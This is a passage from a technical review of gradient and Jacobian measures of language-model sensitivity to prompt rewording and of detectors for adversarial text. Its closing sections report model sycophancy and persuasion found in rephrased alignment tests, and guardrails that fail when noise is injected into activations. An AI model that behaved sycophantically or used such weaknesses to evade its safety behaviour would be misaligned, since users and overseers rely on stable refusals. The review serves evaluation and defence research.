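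The gradient norm $\|g_m\|$ is only part of this, because it leaves out the size of the lead, how far the rewording moves the hidden state, and whether that movement is in a harmful direction. As the shirt question showed, a large shift can leave a wide lead intact, while a smaller one can reverse a narrow lead.

### Liu and Chu's bound

The most direct attempt to explain sensitivity to rewording with derivatives is Liu and Chu's paper, which appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They multiply a gradient norm by the distance between the hidden states of two prompts:

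$$\left|\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log p(y\mid h_0)\|\;\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

Here $y$ is usually the letter of the correct answer. The bound is approximate because they drop the curvature term.

They calculated both factors at each layer of 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The prompts combined Zhuo and colleagues' 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the gradient norm was lower in later layers, while the distance grew from almost zero to about 70. Their product tended to rise with depth in every model and dataset.

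For comparison, they trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, and found that much of the network brought images of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models instead move equivalent prompts farther apart, and that this is why the models are sensitive to wording.

However, a bound that increases with depth is only getting looser. It doesn't show that sensitivity is rising, because the difference in log-probability between any two prompts is the same whichever layer the researcher uses for the bound.

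The comparison with ResNet is also uneven. Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means that they didn't rescale the language models' hidden states, which tend to get longer with depth. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 10° are 1.7 apart, but at length 400 the same angle puts them 70 apart. Longer hidden states also have smaller gradients, because a step of fixed size matters less. Growing length could therefore explain part of both trends, but not the rise in the product of distance and gradient, because rescaling the hidden states leaves that product unchanged.

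Evidence that a model fails to group equivalent prompts should also include the distance between prompts that aren't equivalent. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to answer consistently, makes a similar comparison. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence implies another, training reduced the average distance within each class of examples from 0.022 to 0.018 and increased the distance between classes from 0.028 to 0.032. The hidden states therefore didn't become more similar simply because the model had stopped distinguishing between inputs.

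### Distance and direction

Liu and Chu drop the curvature term because they argue that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, but their main finding is that the hidden states of such prompts end up far apart. Whether a distance of 70 is too large for a first-order approximation depends on the length of the hidden states and how quickly the gradient changes. Maiorca and colleagues' check on how abruptly the Jacobian changes suggests that if two templates produce hidden states that differ by a large fraction of their length, the gradient for one may be a poor guide to the other. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

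The bound also depends on the length of a nudge but not its direction. In the three-token example, the gradient of token A's log-probability has length 0.45, so the bound for any nudge of length 0.141 is 0.064. The nudge $(-0.1, 0.1)$ has a predicted change of −0.058, which is close to the bound in size. A nudge of the same length at right angles to the gradient has a predicted change of zero. In a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, most directions are almost at right angles to the gradient, so the bound can be far above the actual change.

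The dot product of the gradient and the change in the hidden state would account for direction and requires no extra model runs. Comparing it with the actual change in log-probability would show directly how accurate the first-order approximation is.

One of Liu and Chu's own checks shows that the bound can be misleading when comparing different output tokens for the same prompts. They replaced the correct letter with a random digit as the token $y$. The bound went up, but the actual differences in log-probability were much smaller than for the answer letters. They explain that the models gave digits very low probabilities under every template.

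### The steering experiment

To test whether distance causes sensitivity, Liu and Chu ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from a second, equivalent prompt, and let the model finish. This sets the distance at that layer to zero. They compared the result with an ordinary run on the second prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge. Its last column converts each average difference into a ratio of probabilities.

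| Where they replaced the hidden state | Average difference in log-probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice datasets, and it shrank more when Liu and Chu intervened at a deeper layer. They take this as confirmation that distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity.

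But the experiment also found a substantial difference when the distance was zero, where the bound is zero too. They presumably replaced only the hidden state at the final position, which is also the only replacement that fits their formula. Later layers could then still get information from the rest of the first prompt through attention. Replacing the hidden states at every position would have made the rest of the calculation identical and eliminated the difference. The distance at one position therefore leaves out part of the difference between two prompts, especially in the early layers.

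Copying a hidden state from the second prompt's run into the first's should make the outputs more alike in almost any transformer. The deeper the layer, the more of the second prompt's prediction the copied state already contains, and after the last layer, copying it makes the outputs identical by definition. So the experiment shows that hidden states carry the effect of wording, but it doesn't show that a model with larger distances is more sensitive. A more informative test would copy only the part of the difference that lies along the gradient, then only the rest. If the first-order explanation is right, copying the part along the gradient should produce nearly all the effect.

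### Do templates matter more than questions?

Liu and Chu used a regression to divide the variance in the next token's logit between templates and questions. Templates accounted for more of the variance in every model they tested except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

Part of the templates' effect may come from how they end. Four of the 12 end with "Answer:", three end by telling the model to reply with a letter, and the other five stop after the last answer option. A letter is a more natural next token after "Answer:" than after the last option, so the correct letter's logit could change a lot between templates without changing the answer the model writes, as in Hua and colleagues' tests of log-likelihood scoring. This could also inflate the log-probability differences in the steering experiment.

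A template may also raise the logits of all the answer letters equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged. So although the template accounts for a large share of the variance in logits, changing it may not often change the answer.

### Which model is more sensitive?

Liu and Chu's evidence for comparing models is a correlation between their bound, averaged over layers, and PromptSensiScore. Within each family, models with a higher bound tended to have a higher score. But the comparison includes only three models each from Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5, and two from Llama 3.2. Two points always lie on a line, and with three points even a correlation of 0.95 has a p-value of about 0.20. The relationship was positive in all four families, which is somewhat encouraging, though that would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to be positive or negative.

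Models in the same family also differ in size, which affects their accuracy, the number of dimensions in their hidden states and often the length of those states. The bound could vary with any of these. A larger sample, such as Qin and colleagues' 50 open models, would help to separate them.

A measure should also predict a model's sensitivity better than the model's accuracy does, because developers already know the accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how consistently they answered paraphrased questions. The correlation was 0.79 for larger models but −0.51 for smaller ones. The correlation may be negative for smaller models because a weak model can be consistent by often choosing the same letter. A Jacobian measure might be more useful for small models, since their accuracy can be misleading.

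An earlier study had already connected sensitivity, gradients and accuracy. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, altered parts of each question and ran the model on the original and $n$ altered versions. Their measure of sensitivity is

$$s = 1-\frac{f}{n+1},$$

where $f$ is the number of times the model gave its most common answer. If it gives the same answer to 8 of 10 versions, $s$ is 0.2. The alterations could change the correct answer, so this is a measure of sensitivity rather than brittleness.

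Across six models, five tasks and several styles of prompt, average sensitivity correlated with accuracy at −0.88 when the models sampled their answers, and at −0.55 with greedy decoding. Lu and colleagues suggest using sensitivity to estimate accuracy when there is no answer key. But the two sometimes rise or fall together. Adding worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 71% to 73% and sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.27. Adding background facts to commonsense questions lowered a GPT-3.5 model's sensitivity from 0.31 to 0.20 and its accuracy from 80% to 75%.

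They also calculated the gradient of the output's logit with respect to each token. In GPT-JT-6B, sensitivity was lower when the tokens they left unchanged, such as the instructions, had much larger gradients than those in the part they altered (correlation −0.76). However, one style of prompt contained the correct answer, so altering the question barely mattered. Without that style, the correlation was −0.57 (p = 0.08).

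If gradients predicted the effect of altering the question, sensitivity should be higher when the gradients for the question's own tokens are larger. In Lu and colleagues' published figures, again excluding the prompts that gave away the answer, the correlation between the two is about −0.25. With only ten data points, that is too weak to show a real negative relationship, but it does not support the idea that the gradients predicted the effect.

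### Which answers will change?

A forecast for individual questions is more useful, because a system could ask a person to check the answers most likely to change. AUROC is a common score for such forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question whose answer changes gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one whose answer doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

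The simplest predictor is the model's confidence under the original wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this on models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They measured confidence by the entropy of the two answer probabilities, which gives the same confidence ranking as the size of the logit lead. For a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, about one question in eight got a different answer under at least one of roughly five paraphrases, and entropy predicted which questions these were with an AUROC of 0.82. Setting aside the least confident fifth roughly halved the share of answers that changed, to 5.7%. The result was almost the same after they excluded paraphrases that changed the clinical question.

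Confidence also helps predict which answers to multiple-choice questions will change when the questions contain typing errors. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*. They removed accents and apostrophes from French questions and added typos. They then sorted each model's originally correct answers by the gap in probability between the top two options. The quarter with the smallest gaps contained 63% to 97% of the answers that became wrong, depending on the model and the number of edits.

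For Qwen3-8B with the heavier edits, Yu and colleagues' figures imply that about 16% of the answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps became wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest. The gap is therefore good for narrowing down where failures will occur, but most of the answers it flags stay correct.

Confidence protects an answer less when the rewriting is more extensive. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), rephrasing turned 38.1% of low-confidence correct answers and 18.5% of high-confidence ones into wrong answers. High-confidence answers were about half as likely to become wrong, so the paper goes too far in concluding that confidence can't predict which answers will survive. Still, a high-confidence answer isn't safe. A large lead only protects an answer if the rewording doesn't move the hidden state too far.

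Information from inside the model has so far added little to confidence as a predictor of sensitivity. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems in sets of four versions that mostly differed in one irrelevant detail. In one problem about kinetic energy, increasing the laboratory's floor area from 10 to 80 square metres lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's log-probability for the correct answer by 1.03, although the model still answered correctly. They called a set sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 in any version.

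They then compared several ways to predict which sets were sensitive. The probes in the table are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, and the entropy score also comes from a trained classifier.

| Predictor | Uses hidden states | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | Yes | 0.77 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | Yes | 0.76 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | No | 0.73 |
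| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | No | 0.67 |
| Words in the prompt | No | 0.65 |
| Another language model's judgment | No | 0.48 |

Mishra and colleagues didn't test a Jacobian norm as a predictor. Their sensitivity probe beat entropy by 0.03, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.14, so with only 135 sets of problems they couldn't tell which was better. A separate probe, trained only to predict correct answers, identified the sensitive sets about as well, which suggests that many of those sets were simply difficult.

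Which questions are sensitive to rewording also depends on the model. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 sets and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. Both were sensitive on only 25, compared with 16 expected by chance, so the questions sensitive for one model only roughly predict those sensitive for another.

The formula for a changed answer suggests dividing the lead by its gradient norm to estimate the distance to a tie. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared a score of this kind with the lead alone in a diffusion language model, which writes text by gradually removing noise from a sequence of vectors. In all nine conditions that allowed a comparison, the adjusted score was better than the lead alone at predicting which tokens would change when the researchers nudged those vectors along a gradient. After they controlled for the size of the nudge, the improvement in AUROC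 ranged from 0.01 to 0.48, and four of the nine intervals included zero.

This is the best evidence that a derivative can add something to the lead, but the test favored derivatives because the nudges were small changes to vectors in directions chosen using the gradient. Rewording a prompt makes larger changes, and their directions are not chosen that way. The Token Constraint Bound has not had a comparable test, since Liu and colleagues measured average accuracy under changed prompts, not whether the bound identified which answers changed.

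A fair test would calculate the lead, the gradient norm and their ratio for each question in its original wording, then reword the questions and check whether the written answers change. It would need more questions than Mishra and colleagues had, because an improvement of a few hundredths over confidence is plausible and hard to detect.

### Which wording will change the answer?

The gradient norm at the original prompt is the same for every rewording, so it can't rank them. Liu and Chu's bound can rank them, but only by how far each one moves the hidden state.

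Liu and Chu compared seven kinds of edit this way. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden state furthest and synonyms least, and the order of the seven also held for most combinations of their 11 models and five datasets. This fits Romanou and colleagues' finding that typos and stray spaces usually reduce accuracy more than paraphrases do. But Liu and Chu inferred the risk from how far each edit moved the hidden state, so the comparison doesn't test whether that distance predicts changes in the output.

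Their other comparisons are less clear. In some models, changing a word in the first half of the template moved the hidden state further than changing one in the second half, but in others the reverse was true. According to the main text, adding or reordering words had a larger effect than replacing a word with a synonym, but the appendix reports the opposite for every model and dataset.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that the internal representations of models that read images can move substantially while the answer stays the same. This could happen because the movement is mostly in directions that have little effect on the answer. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has a design that can test this explanation. It uses the Jacobian to find the directions in which the hidden state affects the scores of four answer options,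 then measures how much of the change in the hidden state lies in those directions. It uses this measure to predict changed answers, with the total change as a baseline. It divides both measures by the typical distance between hidden states in that layer, which avoids the scale problem in Liu and Chu's distances.

Simple features of the text, such as length, only roughly predict whether a rewording will cause an error. In *The Wording Effect*, rephrasing made 19.6% of correct answers wrong when the length of the problem stayed about the same, 28.9% when it got shorter and 34.7% when it more than doubled. But *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which generates paraphrases to test factual consistency, found that sentence length alone didn't clearly separate the paraphrases that caused errors from those that didn't. Both findings can hold, because a real difference in average risk can be too small to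 identify which wordings are harmful.

Measures that use the change in the hidden state also have the practical drawback that a researcher has to run the model on each reworded prompt. For a layer near the output, this takes almost as much computation as getting the answer, so the measure is more useful for explaining a change than for predicting it. Using the gradient at the embeddings takes less computation. After one backward pass, the dot product of this gradient with the difference between two token embeddings estimates the effect of swapping one token for the other, and a researcher can compute this estimate for every token in the vocabulary without running the model again.

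## Do Jacobian measures predict vulnerability to adversarial text?

Adversarial text is text someone has chosen because it makes a model fail, usually after trying many small changes to an ordinary input. Jacobian measures can sometimes distinguish such text from ordinary text once it has been created. There is much less evidence that they can predict which inputs an attacker could exploit. The studies of text described here used small classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative, so their results may not apply to chat models.

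### Searching for the worst case

Low average brittleness gives little protection against an attacker, who can try many rewordings of a question and keep whichever one makes the model fail. If each rewording has a 2% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does, compared with 2% for an ordinary user who types only one.

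An attacker who searches for a harmful change can also put all of it in the direction that affects the answer, whereas random noise falls mostly in directions that don't. A linear classifier has only one direction that affects its answer. For such a classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that random noise must be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change to cause errors even 1% of the time.

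*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended this analysis to nonlinear classifiers and to an intermediate case, where the attacker picks the worst change within a random subspace. For a linear classifier and a random 25-dimensional subspace of a 2,500-dimensional input space, the attacker typically needs a change about 10 times as large as an unrestricted attacker would. Text attacks resemble this case because the attacker can choose only among changes that words can produce. But those changes aren't in random directions, and a model may be unusually sensitive or insensitive to them.

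The direction a Jacobian stretches most should therefore matter more for adversarial text than for ordinary rewording, if some wording moves the input in that direction.

### A worst-case measure tested on images

Zhang and colleagues tested their worst-case measure, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, only on images, where an attacker can alter each pixel slightly. The table compares four classifiers of small photographs. The last two columns give the success rates of two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD).

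| Classifier | Fisher measure | Gradient norm | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 0.47 | 55% | 95% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 23% | 89% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 39% | 97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 14% | 56% |

The Fisher measure correctly identifies VGG16 as the least vulnerable model, and its ranking differs from the CW attack's by one swap. But the gradient norm, which takes less computation, ranks the models in the same order. The agreement with PGD is weaker (rank correlation 0.4).

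Zhang and colleagues also ranked the four architectures in theory, by multiplying limits for their layers. VGG16 ranked as the second most vulnerable, although it was the least vulnerable in the tests. Such products are too loose to be a reliable guide, as they are for transformers.

In another test, they trained ResNet18 to resist the CW attack. The Fisher measure fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 30%. The PGD attack still succeeded 87% of the time, so a large drop in the measure did not mean the model could resist a different attack.

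### Confidence can hide vulnerability

The Fisher measure can also fall without any change in which rewordings fool the model. Suppose a classifier with two categories favors one by 2 logits. Multiplying all its logits by 10 changes none of its answers, so the same rewordings fool it. But its confidence rises from 88% to almost 100%, and the Fisher measure falls by a factor of about 500,000. The logit lead divided by its gradient norm stays the same, because both are multiplied by 10.

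In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in real text classifiers. When a model's confidence differs greatly from its accuracy, its gradients can become uninformative. Attack programs then miss adversarial text that exists, so the model looks more robust than it is. Adjusting the temperature at test time lets the attacks find this text, and Raina and colleagues recommend including the adjustment in robustness tests.

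*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial examples themselves often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. Small derivatives there would make a wrong answer look safe.

### Two opposite results on condition numbers

In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) asked whether a Jacobian's condition number, which measures how unevenly it stretches different directions, can detect adversarial text. The ICLR study's abstract and later slides report opposite results.

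Both versions use AUC, another name for AUROC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the slides, a high AUC means attacked inputs usually have higher condition numbers than clean ones, while in the abstract it means they usually have lower ones. TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug are published attack programs. The first two replace words, and DeepWordBug alters characters.

| Attack | Abstract: early layers, lower number | Slides: layer 6, higher number | Slides: layer 12, higher number | Slides: layer 12 without fine-tuning |
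|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| PWWS | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

According to the abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, attacks succeed by finding smooth, well-conditioned paths across the decision boundary. The slides, however, show much higher condition numbers for attacked inputs at layer 12, the last layer of BERT, a small text model. The average is 38.5 for attacked inputs and 20.2 for clean ones. Layers 1 to 9 show almost no signal. The signal appears only after BERT is fine-tuned, or trained further, to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

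The later result undermines the first one. The slides report a sample of 1,000 inputs for each attack, while the p-values in the abstract suggest only a few dozen, if they come from a standard rank test. An early-layer effect as strong as the original should have been easy to see in the larger sample. The original effect was probably due to chance or to some detail of the first experiment, and the "smooth path" explanation has lost its main evidence.

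The abstract's comparison with a simpler measure is also misleading. Cosine distance between embeddings had an AUC of about 0.25, which Sapenov and Sapenov considered a complete failure, but reversing the prediction would give about 0.75, as good as their best result. They had already reversed their prediction for the condition number, which they originally expected to be higher for attacked inputs. In the slides, cosine distance has an AUC of 0.46 to 0.58, close to chance.

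The layer-12 signal is more convincing, but it may partly reflect low confidence. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves the input just past the decision boundary, where the model is unsure. Ordinary inputs near the boundary might have high condition numbers too. Sapenov and Sapenov describe the signal as independent of confidence, but their slides include no comparison to support this.

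Monitoring the condition number while a model is in use, as they suggest, could produce many false alarms. If the values roughly follow bell curves, a threshold of 38.5 would catch half of the attacked inputs and flag about 2% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 45 would be real. The measure detects text after it has been altered, but the study doesn't test whether it can identify vulnerable inputs beforehand.

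### Sensitivity to missing words

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) measured sensitivity by masking words instead of computing a Jacobian. They masked up to 20 words in a text, one at a time, and recorded how far masking each word moved the text's embedding, the average of its final hidden states. The study covered two classifiers, three attack programs and three datasets of reviews and news.

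Masking a word moved the embedding about 1.89 times as far in adversarial text as in ordinary text. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the unusual influence of the altered words. However, the ratio was nearly the same whether they masked random words (1.88) or the words with the largest gradients (1.93), so the whole text seems more sensitive, not just the words the attack changed.

The comparison included only successful attacks, so it can't show what caused the difference. The model may be more sensitive to adversarial texts because they lie near the decision boundary, or because they contain odd synonyms and misspellings. Failed attacks contain similar edits but leave the model's answer unchanged, so including them would help separate the two explanations.

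Gradients were more useful for detection. Tuck and Verma trained a small network to recognize adversarial text from the sensitivity of each masked word and a score for its importance. Its average accuracy was 89% with gradient-based importance scores and 78% with randomly chosen words. Some of this gain may come from the gradients themselves, since the network received them as inputs along with the masking results.

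The detector usually worked on attacks that were not in its training data, with one clear exception. After training on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, its F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) fell from 0.94 on that attack to 0.65 on BERT-Attack, which substitutes words that fit the context. Flagging every text would score 0.67 if half of the texts were adversarial. Training on misspellings evidently did little to help the detector recognize well-chosen synonyms.

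### Comparing a model's response with a change in meaning

A sentiment classifier should react strongly when "profits rose" becomes "profits fell", so a large response is not always a fault. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, therefore compare the classifier under attack (the target) with a separate embedding model (the reference) that estimates how much the meaning has changed. A paraphrase is dangerous when the target responds strongly to it but the reference barely changes.

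Let $u$ be a small step in the space of possible paraphrases. Let $J_M$ be the Jacobian of the target's internal representation with respect to $u$, and $J_P$ that of the reference's embedding. Their attackability index is

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u\neq 0}\frac{\|J_M u\|^2}{\|J_P u\|^2}.$$

It is the largest generalised eigenvalue $\lambda^*$ of the matrices $A=J_M^\top J_M$ and $B=J_P^\top J_P$, meaning the largest $\lambda$ for which $Au=\lambda Bu$ has a nonzero solution $u$. If the reference may move by at most $\eta$, the target can move by up to $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, to first order.

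A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from a plain norm. Suppose each of two sentences can change in two ways, and each change affects a different coordinate in both models.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's movement per unit step, first change | 3 | 2 |
| Target's movement per unit step, second change | 1 | 1 |
| Reference's movement per unit step, first change | 3 | 2 |
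| Reference's movement per unit step, second change | 1 | 0.25 |
| Spectral norm of the target's Jacobian | 3 | 2 |
| Attackability index | 1 | 16 |

Sentence 1 is more sensitive by the spectral norm, but either change to it moves the target only as far as the reference, so the target responds in proportion to the change in meaning. For sentence 2, the second change moves the target four times as far as the reference, which gives an index of $4^2=16$. If the reference is allowed to move by 0.1, an attacker can move the target by 0.4 for sentence 2 but only 0.1 for sentence 1.

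The index is reliable only if the reference responds correctly to changes in meaning. If the reference's output barely changes when "rose" is replaced with "fell", the index will count the target's correct response as a weakness. If the reference doesn't respond to some change at all, the ratio can become infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $B$.

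The index also leaves out the answer, because the target's representation may move a long way without approaching the decision boundary. They therefore define an adjusted margin,

$$Z=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{w^\top J_M B^{-1}J_M^\top w}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance from the target's representation to the boundary and $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. $Z$ estimates the smallest change in the reference that could accompany a changed answer. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 for sentence 2. If only the second coordinate affects the answer, $Z$ is 0.125. If only the first one does, $Z$ is 0.5, although the index is 16 in both cases.

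### The test on financial sentences

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested these ideas on FinBERT, which classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They calculated the measures both from true derivatives at inputs that blend tokens and from the actual movements caused by generated paraphrases, with a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence.

The direction that most moved FinBERT's representation usually had little effect on its answer, so guarantees based on the index alone were almost useless. With real paraphrases, the index was typically about 30 times as large as the corresponding quantity for the direction that decides the answer, and with derivatives it was about 110 times as large.

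The adjusted margin did better. Across 185 sentences, it predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether a paraphrase within the median distance would change the answer. Its rank correlation with the distance of the nearest paraphrase that changed it was 0.58.

However, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated $Z$ from the same paraphrases whose effects it was supposed to predict. Suppose a sentence is 0.5 from the boundary, and one paraphrase moves it 0.6 toward the boundary while moving the reference by 0.3. That paraphrase changes the answer. Because it moves the target 2 units toward the boundary for each unit the reference moves, it also limits $Z$ to at most 0.25. Apart from the constant added to $B$, $Z$ can't exceed the distance of any paraphrase that crosses this boundary. They found that $Z$ was below the actual distance for every sentence and attribute this to FinBERT's response levelling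 off, but the way they calculated $Z$ largely guarantees it.

The AUC of 0.91 is weak evidence for prediction, because calculating $Z$ required running FinBERT on every paraphrase, which already reveals which ones change the answer. The paper doesn't test the version based on true derivatives against real paraphrases, or report how well the distance to the boundary alone predicts the changes.

Their other results suggest that the derivatives would predict this vulnerability poorly. In the version that blends tokens, the first-order forecast was accurate only until the reference had moved by about 0.03, and every real paraphrase moved it by at least about 0.25. The linear model based on paraphrases also implied that an attacker could change 97% of the answers within the largest distance they considered, but their actual paraphrases changed only 39%.

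Part of that gap may come from the limited search. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, a paraphrase that changes the answer proves the input is vulnerable, but a failed search shows only that none of the candidates worked. Covering all possible changes evenly would require a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of independent ways a sentence can change.

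## Does measured sensitivity carry over to safety tests and real use?

Researchers mostly measure sensitivity on exam questions with known answers, but developers also need to know how a model will behave in safety tests, as an agent and with users. No published study appears to have tested whether sensitivity scores from exam questions predict instability in those settings. Indirect evidence suggests that they would predict it poorly, because a model's stability can differ between tasks and between kinds of prompt change.

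### What a test of prediction would need

A score has predictive validity if it predicts results that researchers didn't use to calculate it. To test this, they would have to choose the questions, rewordings and formula, then calculate each model's score, before seeing any of the failures it should predict. Otherwise, they could try many scores and report the one that happened to fit those failures.

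They would then record later failures on other tasks. For example, they could score models on reworded MMLU questions, then count how often the same models behave differently when someone rewords a safety test. Romanou and colleagues found that typos lower accuracy on exam questions, but repeating their test on more exam questions wouldn't show whether the result extends to refusals or customer service.

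Finally, the score would have to predict those failures better than plain accuracy does, which is hard to do. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They ran each question under 24 conditions that differed in wording, worked examples, temperature and added noise, and counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across models and datasets.

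That figure overstates how useful accuracy is for choosing between models. The datasets ranged from film reviews, on which every model scored 95–97%, to graduate-level science, so much of the relationship comes from the difference between easy and hard datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. A sensitivity score could help in choosing between models like these. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured accuracy and robustness on the same questions, so they didn't test whether either predicts failures elsewhere.

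### From exam questions to opinions and formats

Many tests of a model's values ask for opinions instead of facts. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four model families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of questions about politics and values. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer. This share averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on value questions.

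| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Typos | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The scores for option order may be too low. The most common answer's share can't be smaller than the correct answer's, so a score of 0.485 means the models averaged less than 49% accuracy on the factual questions when the options moved. That seems low for a group of tests that includes ARC's school science questions. Kamal and colleagues describe converting new option labels back to the original letters, but they don't clearly say whether they did the same for shuffled options. If they compared letters, a model that kept choosing the same answer would look inconsistent whenever that answer moved. Without this category,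 the averages are about 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for value questions, so value questions are still less stable.

The gap in stability between value questions and factual ones depends heavily on how the prompt is changed. Someone who tested only synonyms would conclude that the two are equally stable, while someone who tested layouts would find a gap of 13 points. The models also differed in which changes affected them most. Kamal and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a single trait of a model. However, four model families are too few to show whether a model's rank on factual questions predicts its rank on value questions.

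Stability can also differ between two parts of the same reply. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, by Maiti and Chowdhury, tested eight small open models on sorting 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, and include three phrases copied from the text. When the instructions were reworded in three ways, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category as it had with the original wording for about 95% of items. But two of the rewordings cut the share of its replies that contained readable JSON from 99% to 31%. Mistral-7B's share stayed between 96% and 98% across all the wordings.

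A program that needs JSON would fail on most of Qwen's replies, even though the model would look stable in a test that checked only the categories. However, both rewordings that broke Qwen's format omit the word "list" when describing the three phrases, while the original prompt and the other rewording include it. In an example from Maiti and Chowdhury, Qwen wrote the phrases without the brackets that mark a list. Some of this apparent brittleness may therefore come from a less precise instruction. That can't fully explain the results for Llama-3-8B, whose format also broke under the rewording that kept the word.

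### Rephrased safety tests

In mid-2026, participants in a training program for AI safety researchers spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment evaluations, which check models for undesirable behavior. They ran 14 models on three tests: MASK, which measures honesty; APE, which records whether a model tries to persuade the user; and their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the prompts, including typos, new layouts, changes in tone and hypothetical framing. Other models graded the replies.

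The participants expected more capable models to be less affected, and deeper changes such as tone to matter more than typos. They found neither pattern and judged the data too noisy for clear conclusions. The noise is unsurprising because they used only two or three base prompts per test and ran each variation four times, so a model's MASK score for one variation rested on eight yes-or-no grades. If a model is honest half the time, chance alone gives such a score a typical error of 18 percentage points.

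On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the original did, but this difference was less clear on the other two tests. Hypothetical framing also consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though this trend is largely due to a few weak Llama models. A hypothetical question is arguably a different request, so part of this effect may not be brittleness. The participants didn't measure the models' sensitivity on ordinary benchmarks, so we can't tell from their data whether it would have predicted any of these changes.

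### Noise inside the model

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to open models' activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, instead of changing the prompts. Most of the models then complied with harmful requests more often, with increases of up to 27%. Qwen2.5 instead went straight from refusing to writing incoherent text as the noise increased. In a separate test on competition maths, a reasoning model mostly kept the structure of its solutions under moderate noise but made more arithmetic mistakes.

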